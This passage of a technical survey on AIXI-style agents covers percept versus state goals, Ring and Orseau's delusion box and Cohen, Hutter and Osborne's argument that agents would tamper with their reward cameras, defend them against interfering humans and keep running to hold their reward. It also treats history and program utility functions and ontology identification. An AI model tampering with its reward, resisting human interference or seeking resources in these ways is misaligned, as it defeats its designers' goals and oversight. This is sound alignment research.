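Soares and the reader also disagreed about an agent that takes over its own inputs. The reader accepted that the highest-scoring agents might do this under most value systems, and concluded that the agents were effective and those value systems were wrong. Soares called such an agent ineffective because it had destroyed information that could have reduced its uncertainty about what to value.

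### Whether the diamond example misleads

A commenter on Arbital's article objected to its framing of the problem, suggesting that designers might avoid writing *V* by hand if the agent could learn what their words refer to. The article considers an agent that asks its programmers whenever it is unsure how to restate its goal, and warns that such an agent might lose track of them. If the agent defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it no longer knows whom to ask.

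The commenter replied that the leading proposals specify what the agent should do in terms of its perceptions, rather than defining "programmer" in this way. An agent that learns a language, for instance, must work out from its perceptions how words correspond to a world it doesn't know yet. It can relearn what a programmer is under the new physics by the same mechanism it used the first time. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics change.

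Suppose the agent has ten thousand recordings of people at work, each labeled by whether the person is a programmer. When the agent switches from a model of the world made of atoms to one made of quantum fields, the recordings and labels stay the same. It can look for the pattern in the fields that best explains them, just as it once looked for an arrangement of atoms, so nobody has to supply a formula for translating atoms into fields.

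A follow-up comment six months later attributed the confusion to the diamond maximiser. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. The commenter said everyone agrees that this strategy is hopeless for the goals people really have, and that it is almost as obviously hopeless for diamond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently. The commenter added that everyone they had talked to at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, which didn't seem to be written up publicly.

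Arbital's article contains part of a reply. Designers could define the programmers through sense data, for example as the people who appear on a particular webcam, but this may bring back the problems of an agent that is separated from its world. To still work after the webcam is replaced, the definition has to refer to the people themselves, and the agent may again be unable to find them in its model.

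The ten thousand recordings have the same weakness. "Programmer" could mean certain people, or it could mean whatever produces images and sounds of that kind, in which case a good enough video of a programmer would count as one. Both meanings can fit every label, so the agent can't tell from the labels alone which to adopt. If it adopts the wrong one, it will keep the mistake when it relearns the word under new physics.

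The commenter conceded that there seemed to be a real problem in getting agents to "actually care about stuff in the real world", but found ontology identification a very strange way to describe or attack it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the problem that doesn't require a change of physics. Designers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will record, then search for actions that lead to recordings they like. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras, and some would lead to futures that look good on camera but are catastrophic. The model may contain information that something is wrong even though its predicted recordings look fine.

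### What the two sides still dispute

Critics and defenders still disagree about whether a theory of ideal agents should have to explain how a goal refers to the world. Defenders think this comes down to choosing the right function of the history, which the theory can leave to the user. Critics think that leaving it to the user omits one of the hardest parts of building the agent.

They also disagree about how much learning will accomplish. If an agent that can replace its model of physics will also work out what its designers were referring to, rebinding needs no separate theory. The Arbital commenter expects something like this, while the article treats rebinding as an open problem that needs a formula. An experiment could help test this by teaching an agent a word from labelled percepts, forcing it to change its ontology, and checking whether it still pursued the thing itself when a fake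 that produced the same percepts was easier to obtain.

No experiment can settle whether an agent should care about differences it will never observe. A parent who buys life insurance is paying for something that will happen after her death, so at least some human goals seem to be state goals. A defender of percept goals can answer that she bought the policy because of what she expected while she was alive. Critics would agree, but they would add that she expected her children to receive money, an event she would never observe.

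## What agents with percept goals would do when they can alter their percepts

Percept goals and state goals often lead to the same behaviour. An agent rewarded for images of diamonds and an agent that values diamonds will both make diamonds if that is the only way to get the images. They may behave differently once they can alter their own percepts.

An agent wireheads when it raises its reward signal by interfering with the channel that delivers it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the name to rats that neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their pleasure centres. Wireheading differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. A robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything may learn to drive in circles, but its sensors still report its movements correctly. It would be wireheading if it fed itself false reports of forward movement. A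 better reward would stop the circling, but according to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

The evidence about AIXI-like agents consists of thought experiments and a few proofs about idealised agents, and whether it applies to trained systems is a separate question.

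### A diamond or a picture of one

In a simplified version of Arbital's webcam example, a camera points at a tray and the agent has time for one action. It can try to make a diamond and put it on the tray, which succeeds with probability 0.6. Or it can hold a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera, which produces the same image as a real diamond on the tray with probability 0.95.

| Action | Chance that the camera records a diamond | Chance that the agent makes a diamond |
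|---|---|---|
| Make a diamond | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Show a photograph | 0.95 | 0 |

An agent that gets a reward of 1 when its camera records a diamond shows the camera a photograph of a diamond, while an agent that values diamonds tries to make one. Both agents know the same facts and predict the same percepts, so they behave differently only because their goals differ.

Suppose the designers put the camera behind glass, and the photograph works only half the time. The rewarded agent switches to making diamonds, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Anyone watching would see both agents making diamonds and could not tell which would go back to photographs if the glass broke.

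Extra time doesn't reliably help either. If the rewarded agent has time for both actions, it can show the photograph first and make a diamond only if the photograph fails, which gives it a 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98 chance of its reward. If it tries to make a diamond first and shows the photograph only if that fails, its chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two plans, although the first produces a diamond 3% of the time and the second 60% of the time. If an early reward is worth even slightly more than a late one, it starts with the photograph.

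### The delusion box

In the camera example, the agent already knows that the photograph is an option. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider agents that have to discover such an option themselves. They model their agents on AIXI and add a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box represents any shortcut that lets an agent control its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

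Each action consists of an ordinary action in the world and a program *d*<sub>t</sub> for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. Nobody tells the agent that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists.

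They compare four agents that differ only in what they score and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each percept, between 0 and 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 point, once, when its observations meet a condition, halved for each cycle of delay | Produces the shortest observations that meet the condition |
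| Prediction-seeking | 1 point for each observation it predicts correctly | Sends itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much prior weight its observations have ruled out by some distant cycle | Does not use it consistently |

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is a short calculation. Let *P* be the weight the agent gives to worlds that contain a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects in those worlds if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box pays the full reward in every cycle. The agent therefore uses the box once

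$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per cycle, the agent will use the box by the time *P* passes 2/3. If it yields 0.9, the agent may wait until *P* is about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work can therefore delay wireheading, but only the maximum reward removes the motive. The argument works for any prior, so it applies to AIXI. The wiki article *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

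The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence, because it prefers to reach its goal sooner. Suppose that reaching the goal takes ten cycles without the box, while the box can produce the required observations in two. By Ring and Orseau's bound, the agent uses the box if *P* exceeds 2<sup>2−10</sup>, or 1/256.

A prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the real world is harder to predict. If it programs the box to output only zeros, for instance, it never makes another wrong prediction. This agent and the goal-seeking agent stop observing the world because they replace their observations. The reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only its reward, so it can keep observing the world. Ring and Orseau think it resembles a human drug user less than it first seems to, because it can still reason and receive information.

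### Why an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent wants percepts that rule out as many environments as possible. The box can supply few of these, because the agent wrote its program and already knows what it will output.

For example, suppose worlds without a box have a combined weight of 0.7, and four worlds with a box have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The agent can rule out the worlds without a box by running a program in the box. The other four all predict the same output from that program, so their combined weight of 0.3 remains however long it runs. If the agent looks at the world instead, it can rule out three of those four and reduce the remaining weight to 0.1 or 0.05.

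This agent complicates the idea that percept goals lead to wireheading. Its score depends only on the history and its prior, so it has no more of a state goal than AIXI does. It avoids wireheading because it seeks new information about the world, which it can't make for itself. An agent that can make its own favourite percepts has a reason to use the box.

That protection is of little use to anyone who wants diamonds. A knowledge-seeking agent would crush a diamond if that were the best way to learn something. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, but their argument shows at most that it would do what raises its own score.

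The argument also leaves out random noise. The box runs a program that the agent has specified, but a version that could toss coins would give some knowledge-seeking agents an endless supply of surprises. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) distinguishes agents that seek improbable percepts from agents that seek information gain, the reduction in their uncertainty about which environment they are in. Suppose an agent gives two environments a weight of 0.5 each, and both contain the same fair coin. If it scores percepts by the negative logarithm of their probability, it gets one bit from every toss. If it scores information gain, it gets nothing from the tosses, because their outcomes have the same probabilities in both environments, but it gets one bit from an observation that settles which environment it is in.

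*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that noise distracts the agent that seeks improbable percepts. But in deterministic computable environments, both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent provably end up doing about as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of small AIXI-like agents, replacing the utility function is enough to turn the reward-seeking agent into a knowledge-seeking one.

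### How much of this is proved

Ring and Orseau mostly present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the inequality is sound, but the assumption that the agent becomes confident enough about the box is weaker. An agent that has learned to expect a penalty for some action may never try it again. Ring and Orseau use this point elsewhere in the paper, citing an existing proof about AIXI. An AIXI with an unlucky prior might therefore never find the box.

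Ring and Orseau's argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment but scores its history as if it didn't. They say only that they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also claim that the agent won't use the delusion box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally.

The paper then lets the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box receives a reward of 1 as long as its own program is running, and 0 once the simpleton takes over, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. This argument also assumes that the agent knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of a learning agent, but they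 don't prove it.

### Two explanations that fit every past reward

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, addresses why an agent would look for a way to tamper with its reward. Cohen and Hutter give the core of the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is the number that a camera reads from the display.

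Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received so far. On the display hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the display, and on the camera hypothesis, it equals the number that reaches the camera. The designers hope the agent will act on the display hypothesis, but ordinary experience cannot favour it, because the two numbers have always been the same.

The agent can test these hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, because the designers connected the reward to the camera. This refutes the display hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to control the camera's input. The agent needs only a reason to find out where its rewards come from to end up doing this, even if it has no prior inclination to cheat.

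A calculation shows how weak that reason can be. Suppose the display normally shows 0.5, the agent has 100 cycles left, and it gives the camera hypothesis a weight of only 0.1. Setting up a paper with a 1 written on it distracts the agent for one cycle, during which the display falls to 0.4.

- Without the test, it expects 100 × 0.5 = 50 under either hypothesis.
- With the test, it expects 0.4 + 99 × 0.5 = 49.9 if the display hypothesis is true and 100 if the camera hypothesis is true. The average is 0.9 × 49.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 54.91.

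The agent runs the test, and would do so for any weight above about 0.2%, because it could either lose a tenth of a point or gain 50 points.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely on six assumptions, and the conclusion changes in a different way if each one fails.

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment. If it isn't, the camera hypothesis may never occur to it, and it goes on trying to improve the number on the display. AIXI meets this assumption by definition.
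2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. An agent that doesn't may skip a test that would pay off. The paper discusses pessimistic agents, which plan for bad outcomes and so may stay away from unfamiliar actions.
3. The agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. With such a bias, the test isn't worth its cost. In the calculation above, it is enough for the shortest program for the camera hypothesis to be nine bits longer than its rival. An agent that has only ever played chess might have a far stronger bias, because "the world is a chessboard" is much simpler than a description of Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess.
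4. The test is cheap. If it is expensive, the agent keeps both hypotheses and behaves as its designers intended. A short horizon has the same effect: with one cycle left, the agent in the calculation expects 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 from the test and 0.5 without it.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. If this fails, there may be no way to reach the reward channel, and the agent has to earn its reward by doing the task. Designers could try to bring this about by shutting the agent and its human operator in a sealed room for the length of each task.
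6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win. Otherwise the agent may still prefer to tamper, but people can stop it.

The sixth assumption matters mainly for the paper's most alarming conclusion, that such an agent would leave people no energy to survive on. Cohen and Hutter reason that the agent can always raise the probability that the camera keeps registering a 1 by defending the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. Wyeth and Hutter cite the paper to support their warning about AIXI and power.

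This conclusion also holds for state goals, since a diamond maximiser has a use for every joule too. Covering the camera with the paper is the behaviour that separates percept goals from state goals, because an agent that valued what the display measures would gain nothing by it and would lose its view of the display.

### Agents with state goals can still be wrong

Hibbard proves something like this for one very small agent, whose world contains three on/off variables. The variables normally repeat a pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both observations, which gives it a simple delusion box.

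Hibbard shows that this agent never overwrites its observations. To match the hidden variable, it has to know where in the pattern the world is. If it overwrote its observations, it would gradually lose track until its guesses were no better than chance. Its goal gives it a reason to keep its sensors accurate, so the designers don't have to add a rule against tampering.

Hibbard's proof assumes that the agent has already learned the right model, which he argues is very likely but does not prove. It also assumes that the goal's description of the hidden variable matches the right part of that model, which nobody knows how to guarantee for diamonds. The 1% chance of error is essential too, because in a world with no randomness, an agent that had learned the whole pattern could predict the hidden variable without looking and would have no reason to keep observing. Hibbard presents his case as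 an example and does not claim to have proved it for a broad class of agents.

The agent scores itself by the hidden variable's value in its model, because it has no other access to the variable in the world. If the model is wrong, the agent can be mistaken about whether it has achieved its goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

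A diamond maker could make a milder mistake of the same kind. Suppose it believes with probability 0.9 that the stone on its tray is a diamond, and with probability 0.1 that it is cubic zirconia, a common imitation. It can keep the stone, or throw it away and make another attempt that succeeds with probability 0.6. Without further information it keeps the stone, and has a diamond with probability 0.9. If it can first run a perfect test and replace the stone only if it is fake, that probability rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. It would therefore give up to 0.06 of a diamond for the test, whereas an agent rewarded for the camera image would give up nothing if the imitation looked the same.

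This advantage depends on the agent being uncertain. If it were certain that a cubic zirconia was a diamond, it would have no reason to run the test, and it might fill the universe with cubic zirconia.

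## Utility functions over histories and over programs

One way to repair AIXI is to replace the sum of rewards it maximises with a utility function that its designers choose. Its hypotheses and its way of predicting and planning stay the same. The utility function can take as input either the history of actions and percepts, which people can interpret, or the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses. These programs may describe the whole world, but nobody knows how to interpret them.

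### From rewards to a history utility

Alex Mennen, who wrote *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, credits the history utility to Anja Heinisch, who proposed it in 2012. She replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation with a single function *u* of the complete history:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m})$$

If the percepts contain rewards and *u* adds them up, the agent is essentially AIXI. Designers can also leave rewards out of the percepts, so that the agent has no reward signal to raise.

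An agent with a utility function over histories can still gain utility by faking its observations. In the example of the camera and the tray, the agent could make a diamond with probability 0.6, or fake the image with a photograph with probability 0.95. Because *u* also takes the agent's actions as input, the designers could subtract a point for holding up a photograph. The agent would then look for a trick they forgot to penalize, such as a glass copy that fooled the camera with probability 0.9. Mennen objects more generally that a history utility can punish actions that look like wireheading, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the rules.

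Wyeth and Hutter turned the idea into a rigorous definition in 2025. Their utility-based AIXI assigns a number of at least 0 to every history, finite or infinite, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the mixture ξ:

$$\pi^{*} := \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[u]$$

If histories can be infinite, the designers don't have to fix the agent's lifetime in advance, but they can't use just any function *u*.

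### Goals without a best policy

An agent with an unlimited lifetime may have no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action in cycle *t*. Acting in cycle 2 gives 0.5, and acting in cycle 100 gives 0.99. Whichever cycle the agent picks, the next one would be better, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. Mennen had used almost the same example to show that an obvious extension of his own formula to infinite lifetimes would make the agent wait forever.

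To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require *u* to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of any infinite history fixes its utility to within any chosen margin, whatever happens afterwards. The example fails this condition because, after any number of cycles of waiting, the payment could still turn out to be 0 or almost 1. If the designers discount the payment by 10% per cycle, it becomes 0.9<sup>t</sup>(1 − 1/*t*), which meets the condition because late payments shrink towards 0. The best policy is then to act in cycle 4, when the payment is 0.492, compared with 0.486 in cycle 3 and 0.472 in cycle 5.

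Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but it also excludes some reasonable goals that have a best policy. Suppose an agent scores 1 if its camera shows a diamond in every cycle forever, and 0 otherwise. This utility function is not continuous because, however long the diamond has been visible, it could disappear in the next cycle and make the score 0.

Mennen suggests an alternative for designers who find his own, similar condition too strict. In the first cycle, the agent fixes a small margin, picks any policy whose expected utility is within that margin of the upper limit, and follows it forever. With a margin of 0.01, the agent in the example would commit to acting in some cycle after the hundredth.

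The utility function must also be bounded above and below. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved, under some technical assumptions, that if an agent gives some weight to every computable environment and its utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any policy is infinite or undefined. This happens because short programs can describe enormous numbers. Ten extra bits divide a program's weight by 1,024 but can multiply the utility by far more, so the sum over programs does not converge.

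A diamond maximiser therefore can't simply count diamonds. Its designers could score *n* diamonds as *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which approaches 1 without reaching it, but this changes the goal. An agent with this score prefers a guaranteed 9,000 diamonds, worth 0.9, to an 80% chance of any larger number and a 20% chance of none, which is worth less than 0.8.

### When the probabilities don't add up to one

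When some of AIXI's programs stop printing, the probabilities it assigns to what comes next can add up to less than one. Designers who replace the rewards with a utility function also have to interpret the missing probability. If it is the chance that the agent dies, they must assign a utility to every history that ends early. If it means only that some hypotheses make no further predictions, the agent doesn't know what comes next and needs a rule for acting anyway. Wyeth and Hutter examine the rule of assuming the worst continuation.

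They describe a small environment that illustrates the difference. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards in cycle *t* are multiplied by 2<sup>−t</sup>, so a constant reward of 1 has a total value of 1.

| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
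|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

With the risky policy, the payment in cycle *t* arrives with probability 2<sup>−t</sup>. If the agent gets nothing after its death, the policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. If the agent is merely ignorant, it assumes the lowest payment that its percepts allow, which is 1. It then expects at least 1 in every cycle, plus an extra 1 whenever the risky payment arrives, for a total of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. An agent choosing between these two policies would choose the safe one if it interpreted the missing probability as death, and the risky one if it interpreted it as ignorance.

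The death and ignorance interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, since the worst continuation then gives the same reward as death. This is why AIXI's usual definition doesn't require a choice between them. For other utilities the choice matters. Suppose an agent has made 100 diamonds and its programs stop producing output. Under the death interpretation, the designers could say that the diamonds outlast the agent and give the finished history its full value. Under the ignorance interpretation, a pessimistic agent has to allow for a continuation in which it sees all the diamonds burn.

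Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's summary of the paper, also calls the death interpretation insufficiently justified. The interpretation can also have odd results, since earlier work cited in the paper found that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal. Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance has a technical advantage, because for suitable utilities a computer can approach the expected utility from below with increasingly accurate estimates. This isn't always possible under the death interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They also mention an option that goes back to Solomonoff, which is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the rest.

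### Moving the utility inside the sum

De Blanc doubted his own choice of utility function, which took only percepts as input. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves. Wyeth and Hutter's agent can value its actions as well as its percepts, but it gives every policy the same expected utility in two worlds it cannot distinguish by its percepts. In December 2012, Mennen proposed a utility function that takes the worlds themselves as input.

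Mennen reasons that the program on which the world runs, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens. A utility function that takes both as its input is a program utility. It has no obvious place in AIXI's equation, because the mixture ξ doesn't mention individual programs. Mennen therefore begins by writing ξ out. In his notation, *q*(*a*<sub>1:m</sub>) stands for the percepts that the program *q* prints when it receives the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>. The rewards and their weight become

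$$(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Every program in the sum prints the same percepts and therefore the same rewards. This makes the total reward a common factor, and moving it inside the sum changes nothing, just as 5 × (2 + 3) equals 5 × 2 + 5 × 3:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rewards now stand next to the weight of a particular program, so Mennen can replace them with a function *U* that depends on that program:

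$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letter *U* stood for the universal machine in earlier equations, but here it stands for the program utility.

In the sealed vault example, *U* can be the number of diamonds at the end. The agent then presses the button if the program in which presses make diamonds has more weight, and waits if the other program does, even though both policies produce the same percepts.

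The equation has to sum over programs because environments in the table sense contain no vaults or diamonds. Programs also suit *U* when the world is random, because each deterministic program describes a definite course of events with a definite number of diamonds. Such a program has to contain the outcome of every coin toss it simulates, so a world with ten coin tosses corresponds to 1,024 programs, each about ten bits longer than a program without the tosses.

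### Whether wireheading disappears

Mennen claims that with this formulation "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". He is right about the camera example if *U* works as intended, because holding up a photograph doesn't add a diamond to the simulated world.

However, *U* has to give the right answer for every program that matters. Mennen rejects history utilities because the agent would exploit any flaw in the rules against wireheading, but it would exploit a flaw in *U* just as readily. Suppose *U* counts a diamond wherever the program's work tape contains a list of atom positions in the right arrangement. If a computer inside the modelled world simulates a diamond, the tape may also contain such a list for the simulated atoms. The agent might then fill the world with computers that simulate diamonds. The designers wouldn't get the diamonds they wanted, even though the agent leaves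 its percepts alone and so isn't wireheading in the strict sense.

A flaw in *U* that affects only a few unlikely programs can change what the agent does. Suppose *U* counts diamonds correctly in programs with a combined relative weight of 0.99, but counts simulated diamonds as real in programs with the remaining weight of 0.01. In one day the agent can make one real diamond or simulate 1,000. The real diamond scores 1, and the simulation scores 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the agent runs the simulation.

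Bounding the utility makes such errors less harmful. If *U* lies between 0 and 1, the misread programs can contribute at most 0.01 to any policy's expected utility, but that may still be more than the alternatives offer. On the scale *n*/(*n* + 1,000), the real diamond is worth about 0.001, while the simulation is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The earlier observation that a counting rule may safely fail on programs with little weight therefore applies only to missing diamonds, since counting too many can be dangerous even in those programs.

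Mennen's agent cannot tamper with *U* itself. Like AIXI, it has a Cartesian boundary, so its actions cannot affect its own computation. A physical machine would have to store *U* in ordinary memory, which its actions could alter.

### Turning a program utility into a history utility

Program utilities seem to make new kinds of behaviour possible, but for a fixed prior they don't. Every program utility ranks policies in exactly the same way as some history utility. To construct it, take a complete history *h* with actions *a* and percepts *e*, and average *U* over all the programs that fit, using their weights:

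$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=e}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a)}{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=e}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

This is the posterior expectation of *U*, which means the utility that the agent expects after it has seen the entire history. The denominator is the total weight of the programs that fit *h*, which is ξ(*e* ∥ *a*). Multiplying both sides by it gives

$$u(h)\,\xi(e\parallel a)=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=e}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a)$$

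Heinisch's equation adds up the left side for each possible history, and Mennen's equation adds up the right side. The two agents compare the same numbers, so they take the same actions.

A utility function over histories can also be converted into one over programs. Given a history utility *u*, let *U*(*q*, *a*) be the value that *u* assigns to the actions *a* and the percepts that *q* prints in response. Both arguments assume that the agent chooses its actions and predicts only its percepts, unlike the version of AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which predicts both.

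For the vault, the formula gives the same history utility as before, 100 + 0.6*k* after *k* presses. The designer no longer has to know the 0.6 in advance, because it comes from the average over programs.

The conversion doesn't make the two goals the same. After 100 presses, *u* gives the history a value of 160 whichever world is real, but the vault holds either 200 diamonds or none. Someone who could open the vault would judge the agent by what was inside. *u* is also no easier to write than *U*, because it contains both the universal prior, which no computer can calculate exactly, and *U* itself, which must still specify how to identify the diamonds. This supports Soares's reply to the reader who wanted to define values over observations.

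Wyeth and Hutter include Mennen's proposal among those their definition covers. The conversion shows this is correct for agents with a finite lifetime, because a function that ignores everything after the last cycle is always continuous.

With an infinite lifetime, the converted utility may not be continuous. Suppose a lamp eventually comes on in every world with 10 diamonds and never comes on in worlds with none, whatever the agent does. Every history in which the lamp comes on is worth 10, even if this takes a billion cycles, and the history in which it stays off forever is worth 0. However long the lamp has been off, the utility could still turn out to be 0 or 10, so Wyeth and Hutter's definition excludes this case. Mennen's condition allows it because it only requires the utility of each program, taken separately, to be continuous in the agent's actions.

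### How the choice of machine changes the goal

The weights in the formula for *u* come from the lengths of the programs, which depend on the universal machine that runs them. Suppose two programs fit a complete history. One is 3 bits long and its world contains 10 diamonds, and the other is 5 bits long and its world contains none. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2, so the history is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. On another universal machine the lengths may be swapped. The history is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, although the percepts and the simulated worlds are the same.

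If two hypotheses predict different percepts, experience soon makes up for such a change. Swapping the lengths turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 1 to 4, which is a factor of 16. Four observations that are each twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other are enough to reverse it. But if the two programs print the same percepts in response to all actions, their odds stay where the machine set them:

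$$\frac{P(q_1\mid h)}{P(q_2\mid h)}=2^{\,\ell(q_2)-\ell(q_1)}$$

A small modification turns any universal machine into such a machine. The new machine first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, it runs the 5-bit program, the one without diamonds. If the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the input to the old machine. All the old programs still work, but each is one bit longer. By Solomonoff's theorem, the extra bit raises the limit on a predictor's total squared error over an infinite sequence by only about 0.35. But the program without diamonds now takes 1 bit and the program with diamonds takes 4, so the value of the history falls from 8 to about 1.1 and stays there.

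AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine even when it maximises ordinary rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) contrasts AIXI with Solomonoff's predictor, for which the choice of machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. No similar theorem is known for AIXI, and the paper discusses unlucky choices that make AIXI "misbehave drastically". It concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory.

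This dependence on the prior has a different cause from that of program utilities. An AIXI with a bad prior may never try the action that would correct its beliefs, just as it might never find the delusion box, but it would correct them if someone forced it to take that action. No experiment could distinguish two programs that agree on all percepts.

The dependence is less worrying when one program is much shorter than its rivals. Suppose one program applies the same physical laws everywhere, and another adds an exception that deletes whatever the agent will never observe. If the exception adds 200 bits on one machine, and translating a program between that machine and another adds at most 50 bits in either direction, the program without the exception is at least 100 bits shorter on both machines. The program with the exception therefore gets at most 2<sup>−100</sup> times the weight of the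 other on either machine. Physicists make a similar judgement when they assume that matter beyond the range of their telescopes obeys familiar laws.

The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal when the programs are close in length. AIXI's definition allows any universal machine, so designers who use a program utility have to treat the machine as part of the goal.

### What a program utility would have to contain

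Mennen's equation shows that an agent with AIXI's hypotheses can have a state goal. A designer could write a simple one by letting *U* count the 1s on the program's work tape at the end of the agent's life. *U* would then depend on more than the percepts, because two programs can print the same output and leave different numbers of 1s on their work tapes. But a 1 might stand for part of an atom's position in one program and for nothing in another, so no one has a reason to want this goal.

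Mennen writes that all *U* has to do is compute everything that happens in a program under the given actions and "decide how desirable it is". Computing what happens is straightforward in principle, since it only requires running the program. Deciding how desirable the result is requires identifying diamonds on a work tape whose format nobody chose, which is the ontology identification problem again.

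According to *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an agent that uses a utility function to make decisions must be able to evaluate it on every reality the agent can conceive. For AIXI, these include every computable world, so *U* needs a value for programs that simulate billiard-ball atoms, programs that simulate quantum fields, and the program whose simulated civilisation predicts the agent's percepts.

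An agent with such a function would never have an ontological crisis. When the evidence shifted weight from programs that model atoms to programs that model quantum fields, *U* would already assign a value to both kinds, so the agent wouldn't need to restate its goal. But the designers would have had to do that rebinding in advance, for every physics that anyone might discover.

Even a perfect *U* could mislead the agent if none of its programs described the real world completely, as would happen if the world were not computable. The surviving programs would be approximations, selected for predicting percepts rather than for keeping track of diamonds. One might predict the camera's images almost perfectly while treating a locked storeroom full of diamonds as empty. *U* would correctly count no diamonds in that program's storeroom, so the agent might demolish the real one.

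In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down, and notes that his paper with Hutter doesn't address this problem directly. The article *ontology identification* considers an easier case, in which every hypothesis describes a universe of classical atoms, so designers would have to find diamonds in only one known format.

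## Fixing the ontology in advance

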